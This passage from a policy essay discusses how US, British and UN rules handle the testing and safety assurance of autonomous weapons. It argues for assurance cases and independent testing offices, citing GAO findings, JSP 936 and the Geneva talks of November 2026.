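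Other rules could let officials rely on expired evidence. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A new enemy tactic changes none of those three, so the review can be repeated only if someone decides that the tactic counts as a material change. The incentives also favor approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says that an official who refuses must sign an explanation, but mentions no such duty for one who approves. Requiring a short assurance case for each approval would correct this without adding much delay.

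Critics also argue that lives are at stake. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Warren warned that cutting the testing office would lead to service members' deaths. Neither Warren nor Hegseth estimates how many lives are at stake. There is better evidence that the Pentagon's weapons programmes are slow. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, GAO found that major programmes now expect to take about 12 years to deliver their first usable capability. But GAO advised involving testers and users earlier and testing repeatedly during development. This requires testers, and it can save time by finding faults while they are still cheap to fix.

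The pressure for speed will probably grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command that would unite the military's drone efforts and start operating by October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists cover careers, powers to buy equipment and the choice of a commander, but not testing. If the command gets its own buying powers, it will want the weapons quickly and may also help decide whether they are ready. An independent testing office would then matter more than it does today.

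### Britain and the United Nations

Britain comes closer to requiring an assurance case. Its defence safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, calls for a safety case that covers a given use in a given environment. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI. It applies throughout a system's life, makes named senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI, and includes reliability among its principles. Like the American directive, it sets no error rate that every system must meet.

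As written, the British rules therefore fit the depot example well, but having a safety case did not make the Nimrod safe. There seems to be no public British audit comparable with GAO's survey, so outsiders can't tell how closely projects follow JSP 936. The Pentagon looks worse partly because GAO, an independent body, questioned its officials and published their answers.

International rules are at an earlier stage. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reports that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

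The working draft the experts discussed in 2025 included testing and evaluation among the measures states should take, and would rule out weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and control as the law requires. It gave no error rate, number of trials or level of confidence. A single number for every weapon would make little sense, because reliability depends heavily on the task and the place. But the text could require each state to record the claim, the operating conditions, the evidence and the events that would trigger a retest, and to have someone outside the programme challenge them. States could agree to that without revealing how well any particular weapon performs.
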